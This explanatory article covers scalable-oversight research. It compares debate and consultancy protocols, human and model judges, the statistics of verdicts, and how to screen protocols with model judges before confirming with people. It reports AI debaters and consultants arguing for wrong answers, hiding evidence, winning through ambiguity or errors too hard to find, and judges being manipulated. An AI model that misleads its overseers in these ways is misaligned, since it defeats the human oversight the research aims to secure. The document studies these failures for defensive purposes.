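# Validating model-judge oversight results on small samples of human judges

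## Oversight experiments and their two kinds of judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train today's language models largely on human feedback. People score or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad. A reader of a long computer program often cannot tell whether it will run correctly, and when people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that only sound truthful. Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI systems to help the supervisor. A protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge gets this help before making a decision.

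The best-known protocol is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. A false claim is meant to be risky for the debater who makes it, because an equally capable opponent has an incentive to point out the flaw, and a judge who could not have found the flaw alone may still recognise it. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly and the judge is good enough to notice the flaw. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier that would make strong judges better and the biases of weak judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere in between. They thought it was unclear which side of that threshold people fall on, and believed experiments would have to settle it.

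### One experiment, step by step

Debate is for questions whose answers nobody knows, but experimenters can't tell whether the judge was right unless they know the answer. Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this with reading comprehension questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

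The questions came from QuALITY, a public dataset, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Only hard questions were kept, those that most readers had answered wrongly when given 45 seconds to skim the story but that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the story, and each had to defend a different answer, assigned at random. The judge saw the question and the two answers but not the story.

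The judge first wrote down a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters without seeing each other's, and up to 250 of those characters could be certified verbatim quotations from the story. These quotations were the only solid evidence the judge had. In later rounds the judge could question the debaters, and after each round the judge gave new probabilities and either stopped or continued. The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and penalized delay. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped after two extra rounds scored −0.42 with 80% on the correct answer and −2.42 with 80% on the wrong one.

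The judge's final decision is a verdict, and the question with its transcript is an item. The researchers compared each verdict with the known answer. The share of correct verdicts is judge accuracy, and in these debates it was 84%. (The debaters were people too, most of them from New York University's debate team, playing the part of future AI systems. With GPT-4 as the debater, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and the comparison protocol described next.)

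The 84% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the same team ran a second protocol, consultancy. In consultancy, one AI system, or here again a person in its role, argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The consultant defended the correct answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. Judges were right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge hears from a single expert who may be lying and whom no opponent challenges.

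The other comparison is with an unaided judge, who sees only the question and the answers. With two answers, such a judge would be expected to be right about 50% of the time, and Michael and colleagues' human judges started near that level, with opening probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Model judges can start higher. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used language models as judges on the same dataset. After training, a model that read the debaters' arguments was right 77.7% of the time, and a model that saw neither the story nor the arguments was right 67.0% of the time. The arguments therefore raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, whereas a comparison with pure guessing would have suggested 28.

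The conclusion of an oversight experiment can depend on the baseline and the measure of success. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate outperformed consultancy on all their tasks, but clearly outperformed the unaided judge only where the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. They warned that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. If the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it, a mostly truthful model produces excellent judge accuracy with no oversight. They prefer to measure how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.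 If a judge believes the truthful arguer with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two measures are equivalent for debates in which both sides write at the same time, which is somewhat reassuring because the main debate experiments have reported judge accuracy.

### Why models took the judge's place

Michael and colleagues collected their data from February to August 2023. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,476 human judgements and puts the annotators' time at over a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes per judgement if the hours cover them all. A model judge, meaning a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person, takes seconds. Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, making about five million calls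 to language models. They said they replaced people because models cost less and allowed faster iteration. The difference in scale persists in recent work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyses 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 from models.

Trials with a model judge are also easier to repeat. A researcher can freeze the model, swap the order of the debaters and run the same transcript again. A person who has read one debate about a story already knows something about it, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story.

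This reverses the original arrangement. In 2019, Irving and Askell wanted people to play the debaters because machines could not yet argue in natural language. Five years later, models could argue well enough to debate, and they had also begun to stand in for the human judges.

Most of this work is still ultimately about human judges. Kenton and colleagues describe the aim of scalable oversight as enabling humans to supervise AI accurately, call their model judges stand-ins, and suggest studies with human judges as a comparison. However, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) treat having a previous-generation model oversee its successor's training as a natural way for AI development to proceed. In that case, the model's verdict is itself the outcome of interest, and there is no human verdict to approximate. Any claim that a protocol helps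 people would still eventually have to be tested with human judges.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has called for researchers to run oversight protocols with human participants. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda gives the reason that people can step in where language models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol. That reason weakens as models improve, and it applies to debaters at least as much as to judges. A better reason comes from the agenda's list of ways in which human raters go systematically wrong, which includes idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and flawed reasoning. A protocol for human overseers has to work despite these problems, and a model judge does not necessarily share them.

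AISI's list of projects includes small trials to improve the design of later experiments, a first human test of a newer form of debate that so far exists only in theory, and measurements of whether small changes in the input change the outcome. AISI also cites earlier experiments at OpenAI in which human participants exposed flaws that theory had missed. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making arguments whose errors were too hard to find.

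Human verdicts have always been slow, but they matter more as the rest of the research speeds up. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that correct faults such as deception and sycophancy in a model. Those agents did no better when they started from human-written ideas. Human judgement about the research itself remains a constraint. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still judge how far results generalise beyond the experiment.

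For oversight experiments, a fairly safe inference is that agents could write dozens of variants of debate, generate the transcripts and score them with model judges without shortening the time a person needs to read a debate. Each combination of protocol, debater, task and settings is a condition, so testing twenty protocol variants on four tasks, with the debater and settings fixed, gives 80 conditions. With 300 human verdicts in each, the experiment needs 24,000 verdicts, or 3,600 hours at nine minutes per verdict. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision generally, and here they also limit the research on supervision.

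### The statistics of verdicts

How far one can cut those 24,000 verdicts is a statistical question, and it takes a handful of concepts to ask it properly.

If 100 people each judge one debate and 80 pick the correct answer, the 80% is an estimate of the accuracy one would find with an unlimited number of such verdicts. Another 100 people might have scored 76% or 85%. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance from the mean. For a single verdict, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At p = 0.8, that is 0.16. The average of 100 independent verdicts has a hundredth of that variance, 0.0016. The square root of 0.0016 is the standard error, 0.04, or four percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many verdicts.

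A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would include the true accuracy.

Judge bias is model-judge accuracy minus human-judge accuracy in the same condition, and collecting more model verdicts does not reduce it. Suppose people are right 80% of the time in some condition and a model judge is right 70% of the time, a bias of −10 points. With 10,000 model verdicts, the standard error drops below half a point and the confidence interval runs from about 69% to 71%. This is a very precise estimate of the model's accuracy, but it is wrong as an estimate of human accuracy. A model judge that was right 90% of the time would be just as far off, with a bias of +10 points. In oversight experiments, the answer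 key supplies the truth, and the human verdict, mistakes included, is the outcome being measured. This differs from automated grading in other fields, where the human label is usually the truth that the machine should match.

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when two judges tend to be right and wrong on the same items. For example, a human and a model might each judge the same 100 items, with the human right on 80 and the model right on 70. If both are right on 65 items, the correlation is about 0.49. If both are right on only 56, the correlation is zero, because chance alone would give that overlap (80% of 70). Knowing whether the model was right on an item then doesn't help predict whether the human was. Judge bias is −10 points in both cases, so a researcher who knows only the two accuracies cannot tell them apart.

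Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that exists. If true judge accuracy is 80% under debate and 70% under consultancy, a gap about the size Michael and colleagues found, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference only about 38% of the time with 100 independent verdicts per protocol. Reaching the customary 80% power takes about 290 verdicts per protocol, which is the source of the figure of 300 per condition above.

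### Two hybrid designs

A researcher with plenty of model verdicts and few human ones can put the model verdicts to two rather different uses.

A researcher can use model judges just to choose which conditions people will test. Model judges first score all 80 conditions, and the researcher drops most of them. People then judge the few that are left. With four conditions left, collecting 300 verdicts in each takes 1,200 human verdicts instead of 24,000, and the reported accuracy figures come from those verdicts alone. As long as people judge fresh items, the model judge's bias cannot affect those figures. But it can lead the researcher to drop a protocol that would have worked well for people, and the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody tests that protocol. A model judge that scores every condition ten points too low still puts them in the right order, so the harm comes from bias that differs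 between conditions.

Alternatively, researchers can combine model and human verdicts in one reported estimate. Within a single condition, the model judges thousands of items, people judge a small random sample of them, and the researchers use the difference between the two on the shared items to correct the model's average, as in prediction-powered inference. The number of human verdicts this saves depends on how strongly model and human verdicts correlate. A correlation of 0.49 would save some, but at zero correlation even a million model verdicts would save none. Screening, by contrast, can work even if individual verdicts are uncorrelated within each condition, as long as the model's averages rank the conditions correctly.

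## What happened when people and models judged the same protocols

Only experiments with both human and model judges can test whether models rank protocols as people would. Three studies allow this comparison for debate and consultancy. They cover reading comprehension, claims about COVID-19, and little-known facts of science and technology. The studies differ in how much the judge already knows, which matters a good deal.

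### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues kept the QuALITY reading questions and the rule that the judge never sees the story, but had models write the arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of late 2023, played both debaters and the consultant. It drafted 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Transcripts in both protocols had three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked which quotations came from the story.

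The team recruited 30 people and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The team did not select for accuracy because that would have required the answer key, which a real overseer does not have. In the test phase, these people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge. It tended to favour one answer position, so it judged every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

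People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The model judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. For people, the difference was significant both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters or consultant (p = 0.048). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the protocols were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

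Both kinds of judge therefore preferred the same protocol, but the advantage of debate was 10 points for people and 22 for the model. A researcher with only the model's verdicts would have expected more than twice the benefit that people got. The scores of unaided judges help to locate the discrepancy. Unaided people were right 60% of the time and the unaided model 48%, so debate raised both by 28 points. Consultancy raised people by 18 points and the model by only 6. In other words, the model overstated the advantage of debate because it got so little out of consultancy. (The unaided people answered a different set of 24 questions, which makes the human gains rougher than the model's.)

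Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. These debate errors should become rarer as debaters improve, but the consultancy errors probably won't, since a better consultant is also better at hiding evidence.

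Some finer comparisons transferred less well. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate did not affect people's accuracy, but it lowered the model judges' accuracy. People were underconfident in debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Swapping the order of the answers sometimes reversed its verdict while its confidence stayed above 98%.

The study also contains a small test of whether model judges can rank debaters. Model judges rated 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo, the chess rating system. GPT-4-Turbo, the debater from the main experiment, was rated 141. People then judged two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. As the ratings predicted, people were less accurate when the weaker debaters argued. But they were about equally accurate with both, although the model judges had rated those two 139 points apart (an expected win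 rate of about 69% for the stronger) and GPT-4-Turbo only 62 points above Claude 2.1 (about 59%). Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models. That may be right, but there were only 519 human verdicts, spread over two debaters and both protocols, so a difference of several percentage points in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

Before the test phase, the team ran seven smaller human experiments, with between 152 and 578 verdicts each, while changing the debater model, the prompts and the length of the arguments. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. When people only read the transcripts, debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the human experiments with GPT-4 debaters. These small samples were enough to show repeatedly that debate was better than consultancy, but they could not have shown which variant of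 debate was best. With 100 verdicts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about three points, and each experiment used different questions, so sampling error and differences in question difficulty could together explain the range.

### Claims on which judges already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have prior convictions, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. It used 121 claims that could be checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. GPT-4o argued in both protocols and could cite reliable and unreliable web pages. The judge decided whether the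 claim was true, questioned the debaters or the consultant over three rounds, and then decided again.

Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, leaving debate 10 points ahead. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics.

The human comparison has a design weakness because the debate judges were both practised and selected. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, based on thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges' accuracy before reading any arguments was only 1.8 points higher, which suggests that they did not know much more about COVID-19. But starting accuracy doesn't measure how well they handled arguments, so some of the 10-point difference may come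 from the judges rather than the protocol.

Model judges offer a partial check, because the same model can judge both protocols without practice or selection. All four versions the researchers tried did better with debate. The largest gap was 19 points, for the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Here model verdicts make a human result more believable, which is the reverse of the usual order.

In two of the four versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a persona made up of a real participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs, and told it to judge as that person. These judges were meant to resemble the human ones, but their accuracy with debate was further from the human average than that of models without personas. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B without a persona. With a persona, GPT-4o scored 77.3%, or 78.5% when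 the debaters also knew the persona, about seven and eight points above the human judges.

Models matched people much less closely on individual verdicts. Rahman and colleagues had models judge every claim that a person had judged, under the same protocol. In debates, the model without a persona agreed with the person 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 58% of items, so the paper's 50% baseline is too low. The observed agreement is about 10 points above 58%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.24 between the model's mistakes and the person's. With personas, agreement was 66.1% where unrelated mistakes would give 61%, a correlation of about 0.13. In debates, personas made the model more accurate but worse at predicting which items people got right.

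In consultancy they had the opposite effect, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The version of GPT-4o whose judgments were closest to people's was different for each protocol.

### One verdict per person

Carro and colleagues asked many more people and had each judge a single item. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror molecules and very fast supercomputers. Its advantage over the judge was its knowledge and skill at arguing, since it had no hidden text to quote from.

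Each of the 100 questions paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false one more plausible. The researchers therefore first asked participants what they generally believed about the topic, and kept the numbers of participants with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Participants then picked a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again.

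The 507 people were split across five conditions, so the central comparison uses far fewer of them. Ninety-two people answered the same question before and after judging a debate; 38 (41.3%) were right before it and 53 (57.6%) after. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If debate only made people switch at random, the 23 switches should split about evenly. The observed split gives p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests in the study. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 after, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a gain of 16 points compared with 10 in debate.

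### Whether debate beat consultancy for people

A significant gain in one group and no gain in another do not show that the groups differ significantly, so these figures alone do not establish that debate works better than consultancy. The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for people, but the published counts are enough to calculate one in at least three reasonable ways.

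| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Gap in points | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy afterwards | 8.9 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 | 8.8 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy afterwards, if half of each group had started out right | 13.8 | 6.9 | 0.05 |

The simplest comparison is far from statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from debate being 6 points worse to 24 points better. Detecting a true gap of 8.9 points with the usual 80% power would take about 490 people per protocol.

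Comparing the changes looks much better for debate, but the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. That gap accounts for more than half of the 18.8 points, and a group that starts with more wrong answers has more of them to correct. The last row adjusts for this by applying the rates at which people switched in each protocol to groups that start out half right. The result is borderline significant, without any correction for having tried three analyses. On balance the data favour debate, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

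With debate, 34 of the 38 people who started out right stayed right (89%), compared with 23 of 41 with consultancy (56%). Among those who started out wrong, 19 of 54 changed their minds with debate (35%) and 16 of 39 with consultancy (41%). Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, so its advantage came from people keeping answers that were already correct.

The COVID-19 study shows the same pattern. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among judges who started out wrong, Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two protocols corrected them, at any level of initial confidence. An opponent apparently makes it harder to talk people out of a correct answer. Because the pattern appears in both studies, it is better supported than either study's overall gap, although nobody planned the breakdown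 for the 172 people above in advance.

### Why the models responded differently

Carro and colleagues also had eight models judge the debates without telling them what to believe. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after debate alongside the human figures.

| Judge | Before (%) | After (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30 | 57.61 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | 0.16 |
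| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40 | 62.80 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20 | 58.60 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30 | 47.50 | below 0.01 |

Two models improved and six got worse, but only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant. Researchers using a single model judge could have reported that debate helps, harms or does nothing, depending on the model.

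The order of the arguments explains much of the loss in accuracy for the three small models at the bottom. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Averages like these mostly reflect a preference for whichever argument comes first, so they are poor evidence about debate.

The researchers' main explanation for the larger models' results is that these models could already answer many of the questions without a debate. The true statements were probably in their training data, so a debate added little. In the reading experiment, the model judge had no prior information about the story, so it started near 50% and could gain a great deal from the arguments.

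This helps explain why models gained little, and the switching rates suggest why some of them lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 of its 162 correct answers and people abandoned 4 of 38, both 10.5%. Claude corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers (18%), and people corrected 19 of 54 (35%). If people had started at Claude's 85% accuracy and switched at their own rates, they would have ended at about 81%, a loss of roughly four points. If Claude had started at the human accuracy of 41% and switched at its own rates, it would have gained about six points. Much of the apparent contradiction between people and Claude may therefore come from where they started, since a more accurate judge has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

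This calculation is only suggestive, because one of the rates is based on just 5 corrections out of 28, and the rates might well change if the judge knew more or less. It also does not remove the differences between models. GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy as Claude but abandoned only 2 of 168 correct answers and corrected 13 of 30 wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the debater is moderately stronger than the judge, a pattern Kenton and colleagues had seen among model judges. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater in strength, and the small models were too weak to evaluate its arguments. The GPT-5.2 result doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it was presumably closer to the debater, yet it was the one that clearly gained.

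To recreate human ignorance, the researchers also told five of the larger models to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic and not to rely on their own knowledge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 50% to 54% before the debate and from 51% to 61% after it, close to the human 57.6%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points.

The average results for people and models agree, but the models held to their assigned beliefs much more rigidly than people held to their real ones. After the debate, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time when it had the true belief and 27% when it had the false one, a difference of 68 points. Among people, the figures were 70% and 44%, a difference of 26 points. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have conflicted, since they asked the model both to stay faithful to the belief and to revise it for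 a good enough reason. The results may partly reflect how a model resolves that conflict.

Human and model judges behaved more alike in groups. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their verdicts. Voting weighted by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy and a simple majority 62.5%, while people who discussed the debate with others ended at 62.2%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs came out in the same order, at 55.3%, 53.8% and 50.0%. The human differences are much too small to establish an order on their own. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy for the people or the Claude panels, although panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing.

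### What the human verdicts cost

Human experiments take more than reading time. Khan and colleagues needed five weeks of trial experiments and four weeks of testing. They were also short of questions because they could use each story only once, which left 200 usable questions for all of the human experiments after filtering for quality.

Finding suitable people can cost about as much as the judging. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find their 68 judges, which cost $1,973, or about $29 per judge. The 896 sessions took around 11 minutes each, or 164 hours in total. At the survey's rate of about $16 an hour, the judging would cost about $2,600 before platform fees.

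Carro and colleagues paid participants an average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They excluded more than a quarter of the people they recruited, some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and others at random to balance the beliefs.

The COVID-19 study spread the cost of recruiting each judge over 13 verdicts, but repeated verdicts from one person are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. Collecting one verdict per person avoids that problem, but the researcher then has to pay for recruitment and instructions for every verdict.

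### Direction, size and level

The next table puts the main comparisons side by side. The consultancy figure for Qwen2.5-7B follows from its reported gap.

| Study | Judge | Debate (%) | Consultancy (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88 | 78 | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 70.1 | 60.0 | 10.1 |
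| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7 | 51.7 | 19.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 57.6 | 48.8 | 8.9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 2.4 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 50.8 | 48.0 | 2.8 |

In every case, final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, for both people and models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so a team with only Claude's verdicts would have had no reason to prefer debate. Whether accuracy rose or fell from the judge's first guess was less consistent between people and models. Debate raised human accuracy but lowered Claude's, and consultancy lowered Claude's even more. When choosing between protocols, it therefore seems safer to compare final accuracies than to check whether either protocol improved on the judge's first guess.

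The size of the advantage differed between human and model judges. With human judges, it was close to 10 points in each study, as it was when Michael and colleagues used human debaters. This close agreement is partly luck, because the figure from the last study could be off by 15 points either way. With model judges, the advantage ranged from 2 to 22 points. It was about twice the human advantage in two studies and less than a third of it in the other, so no fixed correction would convert a model result into a human one.

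Absolute accuracy transferred least between model and human judges. In debates, the model judge was 12 points less accurate than people on the reading questions. On COVID-19 claims, it was level with people or about eight points better, depending on whether it had a persona. On science and technology questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was 21 points more accurate than people when it had no assigned belief and 7 points less accurate when it had one. The model's knowledge and the beliefs researchers assigned to it could even change the sign of the judge bias.

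For screening, it matters most that model judges get the order of the protocols right, and their record on that looks good. But each study compared only two main protocols, so a model judge that ranked them at random would get the order right in all three studies one time in eight. Screening many variants requires finer distinctions, such as those between debaters of similar strength or between debates with and without questions from the judge. People and models agreed less on these distinctions in the reading experiment.

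## Screening many protocols with models and confirming a few with people

A team with 20 variants of debate can use model judges to choose which ones to test with people. The models will rank some variants wrongly, so the experiment's design has to limit the effect of these errors.

### The procedure

The part with model judges is the screening stage, and the part with people is the confirmation stage. Step by step, the team should:

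1. State the human quantity of interest, for example how much more accurate non-experts are with a given variant of debate than with consultancy on hard reading questions. This settles who the judges are, what the baseline is and which questions count.
2. List every condition, including the baseline, which goes through to the confirmation stage whatever its score.
3. Have several model judges score all the conditions on the same questions, with each transcript shown in both answer orders.
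4. Apply a selection rule written down before any scores came in, such as keeping the four variants with the best average rank.
5. Register the confirmatory comparisons. This means filing a dated record of the tests, thresholds, sample sizes and exclusion rules where the team cannot later edit it.
6. Draw fresh items, with questions and transcripts that played no part in the screen.
7. Assign people to protocols at random and collect their verdicts.
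8. Report every condition, including the dropped ones with their model scores.

The selection rule has to be set before the team sees any scores, because a team that has seen them can usually find a defensible reason to keep its favourite protocol. Confirmation also needs fresh questions, and it is safest to set these aside before screening starts because good questions run out, as Khan and colleagues found.

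Medical researchers have for years run trials that screen several treatments and confirm the best. *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason, Stallard and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that starts with several experimental treatments and a control. At each interim analysis, the researchers rank the treatments by how much better patients on each are doing than the control group, and drop a preset number of the lowest-ranked. In a 4:2:1 design, four treatments start, two continue and one reaches the final test against the control. Because the number dropped at each stage is preset, the researchers know the total number of patients when they apply for funding. A team buying human verdicts would likewise know how many to budget for.

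These trials use one outcome throughout. Screening with model judges is closer to a design that Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011) describe in *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*. Researchers drop cancer treatments that do poorly on an early outcome, such as the time until the disease progresses, and test the remaining treatments on the definitive outcome, usually death. Model accuracy corresponds to the early outcome and human accuracy to the definitive one.

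### What a screen covers

The 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues screened protocols with model judges but did not confirm the results with people. It covered nine tasks, six protocols and four judge models. Two of the protocols were debate and consultancy with assigned answers. Two more were variants in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose which answer to argue for. In the last two, the judge answered alone, with or without the source article.

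The team then varied the settings of debate one at a time. It made little difference whether debaters had three rounds or one, whether they wrote simultaneously or in turn, and whether they submitted the best of four drafts or their only draft. These three settings give eight variants of debate, so researchers who trusted the result could test one variant with people instead of all eight.

The four judges differed in whether debate helped them on questions without a hidden article. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, reasoning that Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. This is reasonable,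 but they decided it after seeing the results. In a screen, the team should decide which judges count before it sees any scores.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) screened a different form of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Their consultancy protocol has no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

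| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | below 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 |

A team that had picked either of the last two pairings would have dropped debate. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy and 31% with debate. The debater changes along with the judge, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference between pairings is due to the judge.

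The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the result: with a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that their original prompt encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject many correct solutions, which lowered the consultancy score. Two teams that screen the same protocols with the same model could therefore report effects that differ by about a factor of two if they word their prompts differently.

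One of their results is a good candidate for human confirmation. On the three pairings where debate helped, a version with only the critic's opening statement did as well as the full debate. If that held for people, human judges could read less for each verdict. It might not hold, because a model can trace a program through a counterexample in seconds, while a person may need the rebuttals to see whether the objection is sound.

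Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have published software that makes screens like these easy to run. A researcher writes a new protocol as a short piece of code, and the package tests it on any set of questions with known answers. Their demonstration used 100 questions and a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge did worse with consultancy than with no help, and they suspected that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Because they tested only one judge, we can't tell whether the result is due to consultancy itself or to GPT-4o-mini.

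### What a screen is worth

Suppose a team has 20 protocols, and the accuracies people would reach with them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that knew these accuracies could pick a protocol about 9.3 points above the average.

The team actually has only model scores. Let these correlate 0.6 with the true human accuracies. The protocol with the top model score is then, on average, this far above the mean for people:

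0.6 × 1.87 × 5 = 5.6 points

The correlation is therefore the share of the possible gain that the screen captures. A random choice would gain nothing, and a perfect screen would gain 9.3 points. Breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of selected animals' advantage passes to their offspring.

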